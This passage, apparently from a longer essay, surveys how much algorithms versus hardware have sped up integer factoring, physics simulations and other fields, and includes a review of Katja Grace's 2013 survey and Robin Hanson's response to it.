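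The quadratic sieve is still used for smaller numbers. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a version for graphics processors, factors the 100-digit number RSA-100 in 51 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, which its developers describe as state of the art. The same program takes 40 minutes on a small 25-watt board, so hardware alone accounts for a 47-fold difference in speed.

### Gains within the number field sieve

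Most of the later algorithmic progress came from using the same sieve better. Before sieving, a program chooses a pair of polynomials, which determine how large the numbers it tests will be and how often they split into small primes. For RSA-130, Cowie et al. tried 15 pairs that a colleague had ranked by expected quality. The pair ranked second to last was the best, producing 1.7 times as many relations as the worst. They left polynomial selection for further study.

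Brian Murphy and Peter Montgomery then found a much better way to choose polynomials. *Factorization of RSA-140 using the number field sieve* (Cavallar, Dodson and colleagues, 1999) credited their method with factoring RSA-140 in less computing time than expected. An improved version helped factor RSA-155 in August 1999, which mattered in practice because 512-bit keys were still in use. *Factorization of a 512-bit RSA modulus* (Cavallar, Lioen and colleagues, 2000) reported that RSA-155 took about a quarter of the computing time predicted by a simple extrapolation from RSA-130. This fourfold gain in a little over three years is equivalent to halving the required computing time about every 20 months.

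Boudot and colleagues later tried to measure how much of their progress came from hardware. Factoring RSA-240 took them 953 core-years on 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processors. That was less than half the figure for RSA-768 ten years earlier, even though RSA-240 was more than twice as hard by the formula. Processor cores had changed greatly in that time, and the team thought a comparison with RSA-768 "would have very limited meaning".

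Boudot and colleagues instead used a related problem, the discrete logarithm, which involves finding an unknown exponent. It underlies another family of encryption systems and can be solved with a variant of the number field sieve. The previous record, a 768-bit logarithm from 2016, had needed about 4,000 core-years to collect relations. Boudot and colleagues ran their own code on processors identical to those used for that record and estimated that it would have collected the relations for a 795-bit logarithm in about 3,100 core-years. By the formula for the sieve's running time, the larger problem is 2.25 times as hard. Multiplying 2.25 by 4,000/3,100 gives a software speedup of 2.9 in about three years, or a halving time of roughly two years.

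That figure comes from one pair of computations by different teams, and part of the gap may reflect how carefully each team tuned its program. Boudot and colleagues attribute much of their gain to choosing parameters well. They simulated the later stages with artificial relations, and these simulations predicted the final matrix's size to within 10% for the logarithm and 17% for RSA-240. They also used ideas that specialists had long known but had not applied in a record of this kind.

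The 795-bit results also corrected a mistaken impression from earlier records. The 768-bit logarithm came seven years after the 768-bit factorization and took 3.5 times as many core-years on newer processors, so many people thought logarithms were far harder. With the same software and processors, the 795-bit logarithm took only 3.3 times as long as the factorization. The seven years between the 768-bit records had overstated the difference in difficulty, while the ratio of core-years had understated it because the logarithm ran on newer processors.

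People can now repeat some older records in hours with open-source software. Hermann Stamm-Wilbrandt used CADO-NFS, the program that Boudot and colleagues used, to factor RSA-129 in 3 hours and 11 minutes and RSA-130 in 3 hours and 36 minutes. These times reflect the combined effect of about three decades of hardware and software progress.

### A forecast based on steady algorithmic progress

Anyone choosing an RSA key has to estimate how much factoring will cost while the secret still matters. Lenstra and Verheul built an explicit model for this estimate. Their standard of safety was the security that the Data Encryption Standard, a US cipher with 56-bit keys, offered in 1982, when businesses still trusted it. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, that attackers' budgets double every ten years, and that better algorithms halve the work of breaking a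 given RSA key every 18 months.

They based the last assumption on the previous 25 years, over which they judged the effect of better algorithms to be "comparable to the effect of faster hardware". As evidence they listed fifteen advances since the early 1970s, from new sieves to better ways of handling the matrix, and they expected such advances to continue. In his slides, also titled *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra described the 18-month rule as "so far quite accurate" and noted that the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko had assumed the same.

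With the model's default settings, the recommended RSA key size for 2020 is about 1,880 bits. Assuming no algorithmic progress, with everything else unchanged, it would be about 1,380 bits.

In *Key Lengths*, Lenstra later acknowledged a weakness in treating the two trends alike. Moore's law may be partly self-fulfilling because the industry plans around it, but nothing similar keeps codebreaking research on schedule. He still assumed that codebreaking would continue to improve at its past rate, since he saw no reason to expect a big change in the research community.

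The record from February 2020 suggests that progress slowed a great deal. RSA-155 had taken at most 20 years on a 450 MHz Pentium II. Scaled up from that figure, the formula gives about 740,000 years for the 250-digit RSA-250 on the same PC with the methods of 1999. Boudot and colleagues needed 2,700 core-years at 2.1 GHz, equivalent to about 12,600 years on the old PC if only clock speed matters. That would be a 59-fold software gain in twenty years. But modern cores also do more work per clock cycle. In the linear programming tests by Koch and colleagues, the difference was about fourfold or a little more, which would reduce the software gain to around 13-fold.

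The forecast implied a gain of about 13,000-fold. On these figures the halving time was between three and a half and five and a half years, rather than the forecast 18 months. It may have been longer still, because the formula tends to overestimate the difficulty of much larger numbers and so inflates the apparent gain. The smaller improvements of these twenty years did not match the gains of the period that produced both sieves.

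The forecast still served its original purpose well. Lenstra and Verheul wanted minimum key sizes that would keep data safe, so they assumed strong attackers, including ones who don't publish. Nobody has publicly factored a key close to the sizes they recommended. Official recommendations are now similar or higher. Giry (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, lists a minimum of 2,048 bits up to 2030 from the US standards agency and 3,000 bits for 2023–2026 from Germany's cybersecurity agency. But an AI forecaster who used the 18-month rule as a prediction would have been badly wrong about the next two decades.

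### Records set on graphics processors

The RSA-250 record stood until September 2026. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with the help of the company's AI model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes. RSA-896 has 270 digits (896 bits) and is the largest RSA challenge number anyone has factored.

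*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing software to run on GPUs, and that factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The software was again CADO-NFS, and it ran on up to 2,048 GPUs when they were otherwise idle, according to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026). Weis's work did not make the number field sieve itself meaningfully faster.

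The formula implies that RSA-896 is almost 7 times as hard to factor as RSA-250, so it would have taken about 18,000 core-years on the processors used for the earlier record. One GPU therefore did the work of roughly 600 of those cores. This gain came from both hardware and software, like the gain from running linear programs on GPUs, but here the underlying method stayed the same. The AI contributed programming that would otherwise have taken specialists' time.

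A 2,048-bit key is still far from being factored. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks factoring claims, estimates that it is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896. By the site's formula, a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times as hard as RSA-896. Factoring one would take around 900 GPU-years, which is within reach of an organization with a large data center.

### Quantum estimates and undisclosed findings

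A quantum computer could factor numbers without sieving. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm runs in a time that grows only as a power of the number of digits, but nobody has built the machine it requires. Researchers can still measure algorithmic progress by estimating how large that machine would have to be.

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million noisy qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2,048-bit number in eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits and less than a week. The number of qubits fell at least twentyfold, but the permitted time rose about as much, so much of the improvement comes from running a smaller machine for longer. This is still an advance, because building the machine is the main obstacle. Gidney's design uses 1,399 error-corrected qubits,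 each made from many noisy ones, and about 6.5 billion of the most resource-intensive logical operations.

*Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) describes a design that divides half a million qubits among connected modules. In the paper's simulation, the connections add only about 10% to the running time. Both estimates depend on assumptions about future hardware, such as how fast modules can communicate. *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number factored so far on real hardware with Shor's algorithm.

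In late November 2026, rumors spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast way to factor on ordinary computers. Martin (2026) explains in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the four papers Anthropic published on 30 November concern lattice cryptography, a different kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The papers contain no new factoring method.

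Two days later, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, reports that the agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that the findings came from both OpenAI and Anthropic and are separate from the lattice papers. The findings may or may not concern factoring. As of early December, the number field sieve is still the best published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers.

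## Physics simulation: faster equation solvers and effective speed

A physics simulation gives an approximate answer, unlike factoring a number, and the researcher chooses how accurate to make it. The program divides space into a grid and replaces the laws of physics with equations that link the values at neighboring grid points. A finer grid gives a more accurate result but requires more computation. In three dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by eight and often requires shorter time steps as well.

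The standard test problem is the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the electric potential around a set of charges. On a three-dimensional grid, the potential at each point must equal the average of its six neighbors plus a term for any charge at that point. A cube with n points per side therefore gives n³ equations in n³ unknowns.

### From elimination to multigrid

Gaussian elimination uses one equation to remove one unknown from the other equations, and repeats this until a single unknown remains. Each equation involves only neighboring points at first, but removing a point creates new links among those that remain. If the program works through the cube layer by layer, each removal affects about one layer, or n² points, and updating the links among them takes about n² × n² = n⁴ steps. Removing all n³ unknowns therefore takes about n⁷ steps.

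The Gauss-Seidel method instead starts with a guess and sweeps through the grid, resetting each value to satisfy its own equation. A sweep takes only about n³ steps, but corrections spread slowly from point to point, so the method needs about n² sweeps. Successive over-relaxation moves each value further than its own equation requires, and with the right amount of overshoot it needs only about n sweeps. The conjugate gradient method adjusts all the values together and chooses each adjustment so that it does not undo earlier ones. If the equations are prepared first, it needs only about √n rounds.

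A few sweeps remove jagged errors, but errors that vary gradually across the whole cube take far longer, which makes the earlier methods slow. Multigrid transfers the remaining error to a grid with half as many points per side, where a gradual error looks more jagged and a few sweeps can reduce it. It repeats this on coarser and coarser grids, then carries the corrections back to the original grid. Each grid has an eighth as many points as the one before, so all the coarser grids together add about a seventh to the work. The number of times the whole process must be repeated hardly depends on n, so the total is about n³ steps.

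David Keyes, an applied mathematician then at Columbia University, listed the computing requirements of four of these methods in a talk. The first four columns below come from Keyes (2005), *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*. The last column gives the values of his formulas for n = 64, with base-2 logarithms and without constant factors.

| Method | Year | Numbers stored | Steps | Steps for n = 64 |
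|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | 1947 | n⁵ | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion |
| Successive over-relaxation | 1950 | n³ | n⁴ log n | 100 million |
| Conjugate gradients | 1971 | n³ | n³·⁵ log n | 13 million |
| Full multigrid | 1984 | n³ | n³ | 262,000 |

Reducing the number of steps from n⁷ to n³ cuts the work by a factor of n⁴. For n = 64 that is 64⁴ = 2²⁴, or about 16 million, enough to cut six months of computing to one second. Hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months also gains a factor of 2²⁴ in 36 years, roughly the time between the first and last methods. In the later slides *Missing Mathematics for Extreme-scale CFD*, Keyes (2012) credits a 1992 US government report on computing research with popularizing this comparison. He adds that the two factors multiply, so the best method on the best hardware gains a factor of about 16 million times 16 million.

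### Why the two factors match

The exact tie depends on the choice of n = 64. The table repeats the calculation for a coarser and a finer grid, with the same 24 hardware doublings.

| Points per side | Algorithmic gain | Equivalent years of hardware progress | Algorithmic share over 36 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2¹⁶ (66,000) | 24 | 40% |
| 64 | 2²⁴ (17 million) | 36 | 50% |
| 256 | 2³² (4.3 billion) | 48 | 57% |

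Keyes acknowledges in a footnote that the algorithmic factor grows with problem size. The claim that algorithms matched Moore's law therefore holds for this equation at only one grid size. Algorithms fell well behind Moore's law on a grid with 16 points per side and were well ahead of it on a grid with 256.

The algorithmic share depends even more on the starting date. By Keyes's formulas, over-relaxation had already cut the number of steps about 44,000-fold by 1950. Over the next 34 years, algorithms cut it by a further factor of only 384, or fewer than nine doublings in speed, while hardware at the assumed rate would have doubled in speed almost 23 times. The algorithmic share is therefore about 27% when counted from 1950. The gain before 1950 is also rather hypothetical, because elimination on this grid requires storing about a billion numbers, far more than any computer of 1947 could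 hold.

The trend could not have continued. Any method has to write down n³ values, so it needs at least about n³ steps, and multigrid reached that limit in 1984. Later work could reduce only the constant factor. Extrapolating the 18-month halving time from the first 36 years would have predicted gains that were mathematically impossible for this problem.

The hardware factor also rests on an assumption, that speed doubled every 18 months for 36 years. The Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for fast scientific programs, provides measurements for later decades. According to Keyes, the winners reached one gigaflop (a billion arithmetic operations per second) in 1988 and 1.35 million gigaflops in 2008. Doubling every 18 months would have multiplied speed by only about 10,000. Larger budgets do not explain all of the difference, because the cost per gigaflop among prizewinners fell from $2.5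 million in 1989 to $8 in 2009. Much of the extra speed came from running many processors at once, which required programmers to adapt their code. Moore's law can therefore understate hardware's contribution in this field.

Counting steps also overstates the speedup on modern machines. In the *SIAM News* article *Taking on the ITER Challenge, Scientists Look to Innovative Algorithms, Petascale Computers*, Sipics (2006) quotes Keyes as saying that fetching a number from main memory takes about 100 times as long as an arithmetic operation on it. Most processors therefore ran at slightly over 1% of their potential, while programs that kept reusing nearby data could come close to 100%. Elimination reuses data much more than multigrid does, so multigrid's advantage in time is smaller than its advantage in steps.

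### Solvers inside real fusion codes

Working simulations gained much less from new solvers. Keyes describes three programs that simulate plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in a fusion reactor. All three spent well over 90% of their time solving systems of linear equations, so they should have benefited greatly from better solvers.

One of them, M3D, switched to multigrid, and its solver became four to five times faster. The gain was far below 16-million-fold because that figure compares multigrid with the elimination method of 1947, and M3D had already been using a fairly modern iterative method. Another program, AORSA, adopted a different mathematical description of the plasma, which cut the time to solve its equations by a factor of 100 and its memory use from 780 gigabytes to 26. Full production runs became only 27 times faster because the rest of the program had not sped up.

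The developers of the third program, NIMROD, sped it up by replacing an iterative solver with SuperLU, a modern form of elimination that skips most of the zeros. This change went in the opposite direction from the Poisson table. NERSC, the US supercomputing center for energy research, reported in *Improved Algorithm Speeds Up Fusion Code by a Factor of 5* (2003) that the program then ran four to five times faster. Iterative methods had trouble with NIMROD's equations, which are less regular than Poisson's. The ranking of methods on the standard test problem is therefore a poor guide to which will be fastest on a harder one.

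### Effective gigaflops

*A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2004), a US Department of Energy report that Keyes helped to edit, puts gains from better algorithms on the same scale as gains from hardware. Its charts for fusion and combustion show "effective" speed rising over several decades because of both. The combustion chart measures speed in effective gigaflops, on a scale from one to ten billion.

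Effective speed is an early form of effective compute, and the conversion appears to work the same way. If a new method needs a hundredth of the operations to produce the same simulation, a one-gigaflop computer running it has an effective speed of 100 gigaflops, though only for that kind of simulation.

The combustion chart marks successive computers, such as the Cray 2, and improvements in method. One improvement, adaptive mesh refinement, uses a fine grid only where the simulation needs it, such as at the thin edge of a flame, and moves the fine region with the flame. Another removes sound waves from the equations, so the program no longer needs the very short time steps required to follow sound, which crosses a grid cell much faster than a flame does.

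Keyes gives a speedup of 10,000 for a simulation of a turbulent flame with 84 chemical reactions and lists it next to adaptive mesh refinement. But the Department of Energy puts the gain from adaptive refinement alone at 10 to 100 times for the problems of the day. Most of the remaining factor probably came from leaving sound waves out of the simulation. Effective speed therefore depends heavily on the baseline, because the same program on the same machine gets a figure a hundred or more times higher if the older method it is compared with has to track sound.

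The department's report states that algorithmic advances in combustion had contributed at least as much as hardware. Grace similarly found that gains from other sources in the fusion chart looked about as large as those from hardware, but noted that the chart came with little explanation and that its makers had probably selected examples with a lot of progress. The report argued for "major, new, carefully balanced investments" in simulation. Since it requested money for both computers and algorithms, its writers had more reason to exaggerate the total progress than to favor one source over the other.

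### Ten orders of magnitude for spin models

The same report makes a more extreme claim about spin models, which physicists use to study magnetism. A spin model is a grid of tiny magnets that influence their neighbors. A simulation repeatedly picks a magnet at random and flips it with a probability that depends on the temperature and the neighboring magnets. The Department of Energy, citing the physicist David Landau, credits faster computers with a speedup of three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, and better theory and algorithms with another seven. The total speedup is therefore ten billion, with theory and algorithms contributing 70% of the orders of magnitude.

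A gain of seven orders of magnitude is plausible for some simulations. Near the temperature at which a material loses its magnetism, large patches of the tiny magnets inside it point the same way, and a simulation that flips them one at a time takes extremely long to produce a new pattern. In the late 1980s physicists found ways to flip whole patches at once. The report doesn't include a grid size, and the claim means little without one, because the speedup grows roughly with the square of the grid's width.

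The hardware figure of three orders of magnitude in 25 years looks too low, because it implies one doubling every two and a half years. At the 18-month rate that Keyes used for the Poisson equation, hardware would have gained five orders of magnitude, and the algorithmic share would fall to 58%, still more than half.

The report's chapter on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the particles inside protons and neutrons, shows why such shares can mislead. These simulations use a four-dimensional grid, and the computation they require grows as the seventh power of the grid's fineness. An improved formula that gives the same accuracy with twice the spacing therefore reduces the computation by a factor of up to 2⁷, or 128. Physicists in the field judged that improved formulas had recently contributed far more than faster computers. Yet these formulas took much more computing power to use, and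 the most promising ones were still out of reach for realistic simulations. Some of the algorithmic progress therefore depended on faster hardware.

### A forecast of twelve orders of magnitude

Researchers also used these trends to make forecasts. ITER is an international fusion reactor in southern France, designed to hold plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. In *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* (2003), Jardin, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, wrote that full simulations of such a reactor could be possible in five to ten years with an aggressive research program. He estimated they would need 100 to 10,000 times the effective speed then available.

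Three years later, Keyes and Jardin drew up a much more detailed and ambitious roadmap. As Sipics reports, simulating one ITER experiment with the most common methods of 2006 would have taken about 10²⁴ operations. Keyes expected better algorithms to reduce this to 10¹⁵. Together with faster computers, the total speedup over the next decade could be as much as 12 orders of magnitude:

| Source of speedup | Orders of magnitude |
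|---|---|
| More processors working in parallel | 1.5 |
| Faster and more efficient processors | 1.5 |
| Adaptive grids | 4 |
| Higher-order elements | 1 |
| Coordinates that follow the magnetic field | 1 |
| Implicit time steps | 3 |

Keyes summed this up as "hardware 3, software 9", which is an algorithmic share of 75%.

Adaptive grids save work because as little as 1% of the reactor's volume may need the finest resolution. Higher-order elements describe the plasma between grid points with more elaborate curves, so 10 points in each direction can give the accuracy of 100. In three dimensions that means a thousandth as many points, but each takes more work and the resulting equations are harder to solve, which may be why the roadmap counted only one order of magnitude. Aligning the grid with the magnetic field also saves work, because conditions change much more slowly along the field than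 across it, so the grid can be coarser in that direction.

Implicit time steps, like removing sound waves from a flame simulation, avoid the short steps that fast waves would otherwise require. An explicit method calculates the next state directly from the current one, and it becomes unstable if the fastest wave travels much more than one grid cell per step. In the ITER fusion reactor, these waves are up to a million times faster than the changes researchers care about. An implicit method solves a system of equations for the next state and remains stable with much longer steps. If each step takes a thousand times as much computation but the program needs a million times fewer steps, the simulation takes a thousand times less computation overall. In *Review of implicit methods for the magnetohydrodynamic description of magnetically confined plasmas*, Jardin (2010) calls such methods essential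 for predicting slowly growing instabilities.

The hardware forecast was nearly right. The fastest supercomputer in June 2006, BlueGene/L, ran at 281 teraflops (trillion operations per second) on the standard benchmark. Ten years later the leader, China's Sunway TaihuLight, reached 93,000 teraflops, a gain of 2.5 orders of magnitude. The gain passed three orders in 2020, when Japan's Fugaku entered the rankings. These figures somewhat overstate the machines' useful speed, since fusion codes typically reached only 2–10% of peak speed when Jardin wrote in 2003.

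The software forecast is much harder to check, because no yearly ranking records how many operations an ITER simulation takes. There were reasons to doubt it at the time. The roadmap multiplied its gains together, although adaptive grids and higher-order elements both save work by using fewer points where the plasma is smooth. Its two largest items, adaptive grids and implicit steps, also had to work in the same program, and two years earlier the Department of Energy had reported that fundamental questions about combining them remained open. The report's climate chapter also warned that algorithmic improvements are harder to forecast than hardware improvements.

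The target looks very optimistic compared with simulations of the time. According to the Department of Energy, the largest plasma calculations in 2004 took about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. These simulated about a millisecond of simplified turbulence, or a single large-scale instability in one of the smallest experiments. Keyes hoped to simulate a whole operating cycle of a far larger reactor with a thirtieth as many operations.

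Exascale computers, which perform at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, arrived in 2022. At full speed, one of them could complete the original 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, without any better algorithms. At 2–10% of peak speed, it would take four to nineteen months. If software had improved by all nine orders of magnitude, a desktop computer that sustains 100 gigaflops could solve the same problem in less than three hours.

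By 2025 fusion researchers were using exascale machines largely for more detailed models, including simulations that couple turbulence in the plasma's core with turbulence at its edge. These models need much more computation than the fluid equations behind the roadmap, so heavy use of supercomputers does not prove that the forecast failed. A fair test would be to run methods from 2006 and from today on the same ITER case, to the same accuracy, and count the operations. Until someone does this, the nine orders of magnitude are better treated as possible gains than as evidence of how fast algorithms improved. Keyes had become more cautious by 2012, when he titled a slide "Extrapolating exponentials is unwise".

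### Weather models that learn from past weather

Weather and climate researchers have often used extra computing power to make their models more detailed rather than to run old ones faster. The climate chapter in the Department of Energy's report lists the improvements they wanted in 2004, including finer grids, more physical processes, longer runs and more repetitions. Together these would have taken 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much computing as a standard simulation. Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess ratings, also found that computing power was important to progress in fields including weather prediction.

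In the early 2020s, learned weather models became competitive with conventional ones. A conventional model calculates the motion of air and moisture from the laws of physics, in time steps of minutes. A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict, for example, the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip and was more accurate than the leading conventional model on most measures. The European weather center, which runs that conventional model, has also issued forecasts from its own learned model since 2025.

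A learned weather model runs enormously faster than a program that solves the physical equations, but the two do not solve the same problem. Poisson methods can be compared by counting their steps because they all approach the same answer. A learned model does not solve the equations, so researchers have to judge it by how well its forecasts match the weather, much as they judge chess programs by their results, and the outcome depends on how they measure the match. A network trained to minimize its average error tends to blur fine detail when the forecast is uncertain, which improves its average score but can make it worse at predicting the strength of a storm.

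The amount of computing behind a forecast also depends on which steps are counted. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips, as much computing as roughly 1.3 million of its ten-day forecasts. It was trained on historical data from a conventional physics model, the kind of program it outperforms, which had combined decades of observations into a complete record of the atmosphere. GraphCast also needs a similar analysis of current observations to start each forecast, so part of its speed depends on computing that such models have already done.

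## Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six domains

Grace's 2013 report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, covers most of the fields described so far. Its six domains are SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring, physics simulation, operations research (mostly linear and integer programming) and machine learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned the report as part of its research on the intelligence explosion.

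Earlier that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had written a paper on "intelligence explosion microeconomics", the question of how much further progress an AI would get from each improvement it made to itself. MIRI collected the data to help answer that question, according to its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*. MIRI later wrote in *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) that the paper had made the survey possible, but that MIRI still "had to commission" it.

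Besides measuring the speed of progress, Grace asked whether algorithms improve in rare, large jumps or in small, steady steps. With large jumps, a small group with one good idea might get far ahead of everyone else, whereas rivals can more easily keep up when progress is steady. She also asked whether progress slows as a field matures, how much it depends on the number of researchers, and how much developers gain from each other's work. She thought each question deserved thorough research and called her paper "a collection of first glances". MIRI wrote in its review of the year that research of this kind usually shifted its views only slightly, and that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to change the odds on an important question by a factor of two.

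### Outputs without inputs

Grace mainly collected data on outputs, such as solving times and ratings, and assumed that effort stayed roughly constant over a few years. Ideally, she would have measured how much improvement a year of a researcher's time produces, but it is hard to find out how long people spend on a chess program, or how many of their ideas come from others. She noted that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs, and that US military funding for biometrics roughly doubled between 2007 and 2011, but she could not use such facts to calculate how much improvement a given amount of effort produced.

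Where Grace had no direct test of the software, she subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution, assuming that developers used current machines. She analyzed the SAT competition results herself, but much of the other evidence came from published work, and 22 of the report's 50 charts are reprinted from other people's papers and slides. She suggested running historical programs on modern machines, which Koch and colleagues and the curators of the SAT museum later did.

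Grace's evidence on sharing code came from open-source chess engines. Robert Houdart, who wrote the then top-rated program Houdini, said it would not have been nearly as strong without ideas from two open-source engines, Stockfish and IPPOLIT. Yet top ratings had hardly risen since 2008, so Grace saw no general acceleration that she could credit to open source. Five years was too short to settle the question. Stockfish later improved quickly, but that doesn't show how much sharing contributed.

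### Where the headline comes from

Grace's main finding was that algorithmic gains had been 50–100% as large as hardware gains, or a third to a half of the total. She did not show how she derived this range from the separate domains. The table converts the rates in her summary and conclusions to the same scale, assuming that hardware doubles in speed every two years.

| Domain | Finding in the survey | Algorithmic gain as a percentage of hardware gain |
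|---|---|---|
| SAT | About 10% less time each year | 30% |
| Chess | Hardware responsible for about half of progress | 100% |
| Go | Hardware responsible for about half of progress | 100% |
| Physics simulation | Hardware responsible for about half of progress | 100% |
| Integer programming | Speed doubles every year | 200% |
| Factoring | No split between hardware and algorithms | – |
| Machine learning | No split between hardware and algorithms | – |

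At a 10% annual reduction, SAT solving time halves in 6.6 years, while hardware doubles in speed 3.3 times. Integer programming software doubles in speed twice for each hardware doubling.

Three of the five results are at the very top of Grace's range, one is well below it and one is twice its upper limit. No single assumption about how fast hardware improved would bring all five into the range. The SAT figure would rise to 50% only if hardware took at least 3.3 years to double in speed, while the integer programming figure would fall to 100% only if hardware speed doubled at least once a year.

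The SAT and integer programming rates came from running successive programs on the same or similar machines. The three results of 100% rest on less direct evidence. For physics, Grace relied on a published chart that probably overrepresented fast-improving examples. For chess, estimates of how much a faster machine adds to playing strength put the algorithmic gain anywhere from 30% to 233% of the hardware gain, so "about half" is a rough midpoint.

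Better figures for SAT and integer programming would fit the headline more closely. Grace's detailed SAT data show solving times falling by 19% a year on repeated industrial and handcrafted problems, which gives 61%. Her two results for random problems give 37% and 99%. The doubling rate for integer programming may be an overestimate. Lodi's direct comparison of CPLEX versions gives 76%, which is almost certainly too low.

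The headline range is reasonable as an impression that algorithms and hardware contributed broadly similar amounts. It is not an average of the six domains, and its endpoints are not the lowest and highest values Grace found. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace co-founded, repeated the range "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) and added that it had not recently examined the topic carefully.

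Grace also concluded that improvement tended to be incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years. Her own data fit this only loosely, since progress in chess and SAT was uneven even over a few years, and some versions of the integer programming solvers brought more than five times as much progress as others. She acknowledged that little could be inferred from the data about long-term trends on particular problems. Later tests of SAT solvers, which found a jump every three to five years, suggest that the smoothness comes partly from averaging over many problems and long periods.

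The data on scheduling employees' shifts, a problem in operations research, were too limited to give a rate of progress. The University of Nottingham recorded how well published methods performed on 48 test problems. It listed 16 methods from nine years, but results were missing for most combinations of method and problem. The developers had used different computers, and many had aimed for a program that worked on a wide range of problems rather than one that achieved the best score.

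### Machine learning just as deep learning began

The chapter on machine learning covers speech recognition, translation, sentence parsing and computer vision. Grace could not separate the effects of software and hardware in these areas, and most of the results measured accuracy instead of speed. She found "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy", though recent progress was faster on some vision tasks.

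The evidence for diminishing returns looked strong. Programs that analyze the grammar of sentences had reached about 90% accuracy by 1992 and only 93.2% by 2008. Roger Moore, a speech recognition researcher, thought error rates for conversation were approaching a floor of 20–50%. Studies of broadcast news found that errors fell by a constant amount each time the training data grew by a constant factor. Moore extrapolated from such results that perfect transcription would take 600,000 to 10 million hours of recorded speech.

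Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, described a common pattern in which an almost trivial rule often works quite well at first. For example, assuming that a pronoun refers to the most recent possible noun is right about 75–80% of the time. Some moderately easy improvements follow, then a long effort with large amounts of data and careful tuning, after which each further gain is very hard. He recalled a translation researcher whose program scored 0.37 on a standard measure, compared with 0.35 for a competitor's. A colleague said that even two points were difficult to gain.

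The chapter also includes an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about the ImageNet image recognition contest of October 2012. Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15%, while everyone else's was around 25%. According to LeCun, the team used his "good old convolutional net", a type of neural network, with a very efficient implementation on graphics processors. This let them train a model in about a week on one machine and spend eight months trying ways to improve it.

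Later progress contradicted the reading of diminishing returns. The ImageNet result was the start of the deep learning boom, and the same general approach soon passed the apparent limits in speech and translation. By 2017 research teams had reduced the error rate on a standard set of telephone conversations to just over 5%, far below Moore's supposed floor. AI Impacts noted that year that there had been more progress in machine learning since the survey. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from 2026, gives a best guess that better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times.

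Part of the problem was the measure, as Grace had warned earlier in the report. Progress can slow on one scale while speeding up on another. If a chess program keeps doubling in speed, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its rating rises roughly linearly. She also noted that an extra percentage point of accuracy probably adds much more to a translation program's usefulness at 90% than at 30%. The parsers' gain from 90% to 93.2% looks small, but it removed about a third of the remaining errors. Still, no change of scale would have revealed the coming boom, because Moore and Davis were describing the limits of the methods then in use, which a different method was about to replace.

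### Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson saw an early draft of the survey and discussed it in June 2013 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, far faster progress than in almost any other useful technology, and that algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate "well within a factor of two" of that.

Besides Grace's draft and the production-planning model, he cited two claims about scientific computing. The first was that solvers for large systems of equations had gained four orders of magnitude from hardware and six from software over 25 years. The second was that simulations of many bodies attracting one another had gained seven from hardware and ten from software over 30 years. In both cases, software contributed about one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as hardware.

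Hanson found this surprising because such different people do the work. Huge, tightly coordinated companies make chips, while many small groups of specialists write algorithms and copy each other's ideas. He looked for a common cause and considered four candidates:

- Digital technologies may simply improve faster, because developers can reason about them formally. But many digital technologies improve much more slowly.
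- Better software tools may speed up both chip design and algorithm research. But people in the two fields didn't usually give such tools much of the credit.
- New algorithms may be what makes each generation of chips possible. Hanson had not heard this from anyone in the industry.
- Faster hardware may allow researchers to explore more ideas for algorithms, some of which turn out to be better.

He favored the last explanation and soon added a variant. Researchers may already know a better algorithm that has too much overhead to be worthwhile on small machines, and adopt it once machines are large enough. Similarly, the number field sieve is slower than its predecessor on small numbers but faster on large ones.

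His theory could be tested. Progress had recently slowed in serial hardware, which carries out one instruction after another, but not in parallel hardware, which has many processors working at once. If hardware progress drives algorithmic progress, serial algorithms should improve more slowly, while parallel ones should improve as fast as before.

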